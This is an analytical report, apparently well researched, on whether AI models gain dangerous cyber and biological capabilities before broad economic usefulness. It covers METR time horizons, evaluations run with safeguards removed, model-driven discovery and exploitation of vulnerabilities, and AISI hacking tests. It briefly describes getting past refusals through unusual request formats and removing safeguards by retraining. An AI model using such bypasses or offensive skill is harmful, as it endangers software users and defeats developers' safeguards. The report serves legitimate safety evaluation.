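# Evidence that dangerous AI capabilities precede broad economic usefulness

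## What the claim says and how its two halves are measured

The claim is that AI models become able to help with severe harms, such as breaking into protected networks or building a biological weapon, before they can do most of the ordinary work that employers and clients pay for. If this is true, a government or company that waits for AI to transform the economy before preparing for its worst uses will prepare too late.

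Two results from 2025 illustrate the claim. In April, a model outscored most virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Six months later, the best AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional's standard. Newer models do far better on those projects. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the virology test consisted of questions, while the freelance projects required finished products.

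### Dangerous capabilities and expert baselines

A dangerous capability is a skill that could help cause severe harm if someone misused it, or if a model used it without permission. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, autonomy, and AI research and development (AI R&D). AI R&D belongs on the list, though it does no direct harm, because models that build better models could speed up the development of every other capability listed. The document also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do (its propensity). Most of the evidence on the order in which skills appear concerns only what models can do.

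*FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for these tests, points out that any such list depends on a threat model, an account of who would use the skill to do what harm. Most of the knowledge involved is also useful to defenders, doctors and engineers.

A raw score on a hazardous task means little without an expert baseline, which is the score or time of human specialists on the same test. The choice of specialists can change the result a lot. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Both groups were competent, but the staff already knew the software. A model that "beats experts" may therefore have beaten skilled people who lacked the context they would have in their own jobs.

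### Why testers switch safeguards off

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities, such as refusals, monitoring, and restricted access. Testers of hazardous skills often remove them, because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen scores zero on it, just as a model that couldn't answer it would. The developer then can't tell from the score what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. People do get past refusals. The Singapore document mentions a system that gave dangerous instructions when users put the request in an unusual format, a gap discovered only after release.

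*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures the difference in open-source models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Its measure of "effective" dangerous capability is accuracy (how often the model gets hazardous questions right) multiplied by compliance (how often it answers them at all). On biology questions, most models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards in place. When the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose steeply and accuracy held steady, so the models already had the knowledge.

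A safeguards-off score thus estimates the model's underlying skill. A customer may get close to none of that skill from the public product, and the score doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The score may also underestimate the skill, because removing safeguards by retraining typically made the open models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, and such damage could hide some ability. Safeguards have little effect on measurements of economic usefulness, the other half of the claim, because a model seldom refuses to edit a video or draw a floor plan.

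### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Scores on separate tests don't share a scale. The best-known attempt to supply one is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, partly because many developers had promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. They assembled about 170 software and research tasks, from picking the right file in a few seconds to speeding up a trading program in eight hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. With the logarithms rearranged, the curve is

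p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human expert needs, h the model's 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For p to reach 80%, the term (t / h)^β has to shrink to a quarter, so β alone decides how much shorter the 80% horizon is.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 15. That ratio of roughly four implies a gentle slope, with a β of about 1. Extending the same curve puts the 98% horizon at a little over a minute. That extrapolation is probably unreliable, since one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length. But the same author noted that work where errors are costly and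 hard to spot needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, which makes a 50% horizon close to irrelevant for that work.

At its 50% horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple can also take different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and showed that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than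 2-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A rising time horizon is therefore evidence partly of dangerous capability and partly of useful work, and can't by itself show which came first.

### Broad economic usefulness

Broad economic usefulness is the ability to do a large share of ordinary paid work, across many occupations, to a standard a client or employer accepts. The most direct test is to give an AI real paid projects and have people judge the results. The automation rate is the share of results they judge at least as good as a professional's work.

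A long time horizon is a poor substitute for that test. METR rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its human completion times are for people new to the project, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic scoring. Horizons also vary widely by field, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen than on software tasks.

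AI systems also do worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8%, after adjusting for task length. Performance improved at about the same pace on messier tasks as on less messy ones, so the evidence suggests that messiness delays progress rather than preventing it.

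METR has since tried to narrow this gap with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer and stayed weaker on tasks that call for judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from a different index, so the exact multiples deserve little trust, but METR's own findings on messiness would lead one to expect a large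 gap in that direction.

### Economic definitions of general AI

Much of the public argument about AI risk centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a prominent definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI's newer statement of its aims, *Our principles*, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

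OpenAI's definition of AGI requires outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work, so a model could master a skill with enormous potential for harm and move barely any closer to AGI if few people earn a living by that skill. OpenAI did not specify how to weigh one kind of work against another, but pay is the natural candidate. The table gives each occupation's share of total pay across all occupations, calculated by multiplying employment by mean pay, using May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The total is about $10.85 trillion, from 155.5 million jobs at a mean of $69,770.

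| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Total pay | Share of all wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.23% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.8 billion | 0.02% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion | 0.05% |
| All three | 246,790 | $133,060 | $32.8 billion | 0.30% |

Registered nurses earn more than ten times as much in total as these three groups combined. An AI that replaced every person in the table would cover 0.3% of paid work.

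The categories are rough stand-ins. Many people who find software flaws or build AI systems have the job title of software developer, and the survey leaves out the self-employed, including independent security researchers. Adding all software developers raises the share to about 2.6%, and counting all computer, mathematical and scientific occupations raises it to about 7%. On any of these choices, the hazardous skills are a small part of the economy, far less than "most" of it.

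Wages measure what employers pay for a skill, not how much harm its misuse could do. A pandemic or a long power cut would also harm the workers who earn the other 99.7% of wages. For AI research, there is a rough estimate of how much change the skill could bring. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, even at the low end of the range, an occupation that earns 0.05%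 of US wages would be changing how fast models acquire every other skill.

OpenAI also says in its charter that it believes AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI". The problem arises when other people treat the economic threshold for AGI as the point at which danger begins.

### The case that danger does not need generality

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues against dismissing catastrophic risk because AGI is ill-defined and feels remote, as people who doubt AGI will arrive soon tend to do. A malicious expert who wants a new pathogen needs only a model with strong biological skills, and large-scale cyber attacks don't require general intelligence either. AI progress has so far been "jagged", superhuman in some areas and poor in others. If that continues, the first society-wide dangers should come from systems that excel in one hazardous area and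 are mediocre elsewhere. The article makes an exception for loss of control over AI, which it ties to AGI.

This is a convincing argument that harm doesn't require generality, but it doesn't settle whether dangerous capabilities come before broad economic usefulness. The biological example assumes a person who already has expertise and intent, and an attack can stall at steps where the model doesn't help, so the harm made possible by a narrow skill has to be measured case by case.

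If AI progress is uneven across skills, some narrow skill will nearly always be ahead of the average across all paid work, and that skill need not be dangerous. Transformer cites translation, where AI has already upended the job market. To show that danger affects the order, one would have to show that dangerous skills arrive earlier than harmless skills of similar breadth, which is much harder.

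### Two meanings of "precede"

The claim that danger precedes usefulness can refer to test results or to events. The first version says that models reach the expert baseline on hazardous tasks before they reach an acceptable standard on samples of ordinary work. The virology and freelance results are evidence of this kind. The claim can also mean that AI causes serious harm before it broadly changes output, employment or wages. Either version can be true without the other. For example, models might reach expert level at hacking years before they can do most office work, yet cause little damage in the meantime because safeguards hold or attackers lack something besides skill.

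Comparing a test score for danger with a labour-market effect for usefulness, as in "models beat virologists, yet unemployment has hardly moved", is misleading because it favours the claim whatever the facts are. Suppose a model reached expert level in virology and in bookkeeping on the same day. The virology score would be public within weeks, but the effect on bookkeepers could take years, since firms would have to buy the system, learn where it errs and rearrange the work around it. Danger would then seem to have come long before usefulness. Comparing an actual catastrophe with a score on freelance projects biases the result the other way.

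People have misread METR's time-horizon chart in this way. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take it as proof that AGI is near, worriers who take it as proof of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. Even using a model's time horizon to estimate how much it speeds up someone's work requires separate data on how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output, according to an explanation written for METR.

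## Automated discovery of software vulnerabilities

When a model appears to have broken into a program, a tester can rerun the attack to check, so software security is a good place to start looking for dangerous capabilities. But much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and they have withheld most details because so many of the flaws remain unfixed.

### Finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it

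A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. Finding one can mean searching millions of lines of code. The finder then has to show that the mistake is real, usually with an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, because a lot of code that looks wrong is harmless. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to take control of the program or the machine.

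Software has long helped people find vulnerabilities and prove that they exist. Programs called fuzzers, for example, feed other programs millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. But people still wrote most exploits by hand. Modern operating systems and browsers have layers of defenses, so a single flaw often lets an intruder take only one small forbidden action, and the exploit writer has to combine several flaws to gain useful access. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks, even for a flaw that is already public. Defenders can often repair a flaw without seeing an exploit for it, so the shortage of people who could write exploits held back attackers more than defenders.

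### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

One of the first results on widely used software came from Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable and previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers had fixed it in October, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and might soon have used. A month later it listed the first 20 flaws in open-source software that the agent had found and Google had publicly reported.

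DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws (86% of the total, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that had not been planted and supplied repairs for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

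The contest awarded points for proving and repairing vulnerabilities. Its results show that AI systems could do the defender's work cheaply by mid-2025. Entrants didn't have to write exploits, so the results don't show how well AI systems could do the attacker's work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and reported either a flaw with a demonstration or nothing. The researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of runs wouldn't find the same flaw, starting with the files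 the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy screened the reports for flaws that were real and important.

The targets included operating systems, web browsers, video software, cryptography libraries and web applications. The researchers concentrated on zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was 17 years old, and a third, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old, even though FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested video libraries in the world. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

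Anthropic did not time human specialists on the same code, so there is no proper expert baseline. The age of the flaws is a crude substitute, because specialists had years to find them and didn't, but it is hard to know how closely anyone had looked at those files.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm almost perfectly, but a person has to judge how serious each flaw is. Anthropic hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The model did less well in a larger check, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the program that gives partners access to the model. People, mostly at outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved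 a high or critical rating.

The biggest change was in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more runs. The target was a test version of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. But both models worked under the same conditions, and the difference between their results is too large to be due to chance.

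A second comparison used about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) across roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had not managed a successful attack from outside the machine, because the system's layered defenses stopped it. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that start from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

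Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This complicates the claim that dangerous capabilities precede broad economic usefulness, because programming is among the most commercially valuable uses of models, and the exploits appear to have been a by-product of getting better at it.

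### Doubts about the size of the jump

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The second objection has some merit. At the time of the April assessment, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic kept the rest secret. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that the reports existed in April, but not that they are correct.

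Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately, and reached different conclusions about each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

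The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and much more searching would find many more flaws even if the model were no better than its predecessors. Curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, is a useful test because other AI tools had already scanned its code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE also claims that small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown one.

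Schneier may well be right about finding vulnerabilities, and the Firefox comparison isn't evidence against him, because it measured how well models exploit them. Publicly available models were already good at finding flaws before April 2026. The ability to turn those flaws into attacks came later and more abruptly.

### GPT-6 Astra, contamination and saturation

Anthropic introduced two new exploit-writing benchmarks because, it explained, no public test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the model came out. The existing tests were saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that a strong model and a much stronger one would get similar results.

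One of the replacements, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for 16 successive abilities, ending in control of the program. Bugcrowd, a security company, argues that the partial credit matters because earlier tests recorded only pass or fail, and a crash falls far short of a complete attack. The other replacement is bigger, with 898 flaws, and left more room for higher scores. *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced it, reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120.

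At the start of September 2026, about four months after ExploitBench's release, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on the benchmark. Its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran these tests with the safeguards off, and the results contributed to its decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

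A model may get a perfect score on old flaws by remembering the answers, because once a flaw is public, people publish the repair and sometimes a full account of how to exploit it, and the model may have trained on those pages. Researchers call this contamination. Carlini and colleagues had already seen signs of it when Mythos Preview, given some known Linux flaws, referred to published walkthroughs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites contamination as the reason for building a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

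Factors other than memory may explain part of the 61-percentage-point gap between Astra's perfect score and its score on the newer flaws. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control, which would make a score of 100% impossible. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the new version appears to give credit only for full control. With only 20 flaws, two easy ones could raise the score by 10 percentage points. Sol's 5.5% understates its ability because the test stopped it after 300 steps. With looser limits, it scored 11.5%.

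Because the old test was saturated, it understated the improvement from Sol to Astra. Astra scored about 1.3 times as much as Sol on that test. On the new test, which uses fresh flaws, it scored 3.4 times as much, even against the higher of Sol's figures.

During the new test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities that were not part of it. Nobody had published these flaws, so the model can't have remembered them, and finding them is better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

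Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for Sol. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker control under the default settings, so Astra probably exploited around two thirds of those that can.

### FrontierCyber

The security testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on problems closer to those real attackers face. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and gives the model a goal that testers can verify. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

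| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The levels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and they don't fit the results very well. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's success rate was nearly the same on all three lower levels. A test designer's judgment is evidently only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. The result at the top level is clearer, since no challenges there were solved. Most Medium and Hard challenges also remained unsolved, so Astra failed more often than it succeeded on real targets chosen by somebody else.

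In the process, it found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. Its successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's would have at the same price per unit of text.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI reported that Astra broke both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. The two teams may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened", and expert-led tests may also bring out more of a model's ability than automated ones. The published descriptions are not detailed enough to tell. Either way, Astra could attack a good deal of ordinary software.

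### Defenders use the same skill

Companies already pay people to look for flaws in their software, so a model that does this well is commercially useful. The evidence for this usefulness is at least as strong as the evidence for danger. In the first month or so of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

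These results are consistent with the claim that dangerous capabilities precede broad economic usefulness, because security work accounts for only a small share of all wages. But they refute the stronger claim that AI becomes dangerous before it is useful at all, since the same model was dangerous and useful at the same time.

Defenders also benefit less from this skill than these counts imply, because after a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, report it to the maintainers, agree on a repair, test it and get millions of users to install it. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. They had patched 75, and some had asked the company to slow down. The count was early, and Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure window. But five months into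 the project, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and only 202, or 0.8%, had been fixed.

Repairs go much faster when a company is working on its own code. Customers of Anthropic's security product used a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That suggests the delay in repairing open-source software comes mainly from checking and coordination, which models have been slower to take over.

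An attacker can skip most of those steps, and may not even need to discover a flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public, on machines whose owners haven't installed the repair. An attacker can study the repair to locate the flaw. Mythos Preview can turn such a flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). If attackers and defenders had the same model, it would therefore help attackers sooner, at least while repairs take weeks to spread. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, once developers routinely use such models to catch flaws before releasing their code.

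### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is an alternative to racing to find flaws one by one. It proves mathematically that a program can't misbehave in a specified way on any input within stated limits. The method has existed for decades, but hardly anyone used it because each project took years of expert effort. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing these proofs. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof and rejects the bad ones.

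In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a test with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), far more than people could read, but a program can check them all.

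According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They don't establish that the libraries are secure, because a program can run without crashing and still let the wrong person log in. Fuzzers rarely catch such mistakes, known as logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

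The proofs project relies on a capability that is both useful and dangerous. To prove that code is safe, a model has to understand it well enough to notice where it isn't, and a failed proof can reveal a flaw. Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that fuzzers had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Any exploitable ones would have been just as valuable to an attacker. A developer can't easily remove a model's ability to find such bugs while keeping its ability to write the proofs.

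The outputs of vulnerability discovery are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the skill itself. An exploit mainly helps attackers, and a list of unpatched flaws helps whoever gets it first. A finished proof is of little use to an attacker because it shows only that one method of attack won't work. Developers therefore have some room to restrict certain outputs while allowing others, as OpenAI did when it released a version of Astra that reviews and patches code but refuses to write exploits.

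The proofs project would barely affect results on tests based on existing paid work. Verifying ordinary open-source libraries was so expensive that almost no employer paid for it, so there were few jobs or freelance projects for a model to match. An automation rate therefore leaves out some of the usefulness that arrives alongside a dangerous skill, namely work that nobody could previously afford.

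## Hacking contests and simulated networks

An exploit gives an intruder control of one program or machine. To steal a company's research, the intruder also has to find out what else is on the network, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. Testers measure some of these skills with capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

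The most useful public record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023. It runs the same tests on competing companies' models and sells none of them, so its results avoid the main weakness of the companies' own reports.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task gives the solver a target system with a weakness. Exploiting the weakness reveals a hidden piece of text, the flag, so a computer can score the result without judging how the solver got there. AISI had 95 of these tasks in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. They cover skills such as working out what a program does without its source code, attacking web applications and breaking weak encryption.

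AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The table shows the 70 tasks that it uses for comparisons over time, as listed in the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
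| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The levels are labels for tasks and don't come with human scores, so a model that completes 70% of the expert tasks hasn't necessarily matched an expert, who might complete 50% or 95% of them.

Each task also isolates one skill, and the solver knows that a solution exists. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take skilled people hours, days or weeks, as AISI noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

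*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organization RAND, adds that these puzzles measure only offense, so they miss any help AI gives defenders. RAND also ran such tasks with human participants and concluded that anyone who can install a publicly available agent can now complete some tasks that novices, and even fairly technical users, could not complete with the chatbots of 2025. This finding concerns uplift (how much a model improves what people can do), which AISI's scores for models working alone don't capture.

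### From apprentice to expert tasks

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and half of them by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

Scores on the expert tasks then rose quickly. No model had completed one before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. A few weeks after that, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and 99% on practitioner tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt at the two higher levels, 20 times the limit at the two lower levels. The higher limit may partly explain how quickly scores rose.

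Published reports give both 73% and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. AISI published the higher figure in April, and The Decoder took the lower one from AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5. Both figures must describe the older of the two versions AISI tested, because AISI published its results for the newer version after both figures and said that version had not appeared in any of its previous reports.

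The gap between 68.6% and 73% most likely comes from a small change in the test or a fresh set of runs. AISI's comparison gave four models' scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6%. All four correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. On that scale, 68.6% is 72 successes and 73% is 77. Replacing or regrading a single task could account for the difference of five, and the suite was still changing, since AISI counted 96 tasks in it by the summer. Random variation between runs could also account for the difference.

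Either way, the difference is too small to matter. So is GPT-5.5's three-success lead over Mythos Preview, which was within the margin of error.

How Mythos Preview compares with GPT-5.5 depends on which version of Mythos Preview is tested. Epoch AI found that the older version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. People who called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with a version the partners weren't using.

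### A contest against human teams

Open competitions provide human scores, which AISI's levels lack. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes the AI track at the March 2025 *Cyber Apocalypse*, an annual contest run by the security training company Hack The Box. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. Two AI teams entered a total of four agents.

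The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, around 800th place. It was in the top 21% of teams that solved anything, which is the fairer comparison because more than half of the registered teams solved nothing and many of them may hardly have tried.

The agent did well against a mixed field but far worse than the best human teams. The contest took place before any model had completed one of AISI's expert-level tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would rank.

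### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also converts its results into a time horizon like METR's. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

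In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

so the change in the estimate raised the implied growth from 2.8 times a year to 5.9 times.

Some of the drop in the estimated doubling time probably comes from the choice of period. The 8-month figure in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s trends report was an upper bound, fitted to models going back to early 2023, and it relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up then, leaving out the slower years would shorten the doubling time even with no new data. AISI regards the change as a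 real acceleration, but it may have begun a year before the estimates changed.

The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from METR's software tasks, so hacking doesn't seem to have improved faster than programming over this period.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. Measuring an 80% horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

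The token limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it also makes the published horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times that limit, and finds that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget.

GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks but almost never failed the longest ones, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that people finish in less than a working day. As with METR's tasks, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

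### Lyptus Research's estimate

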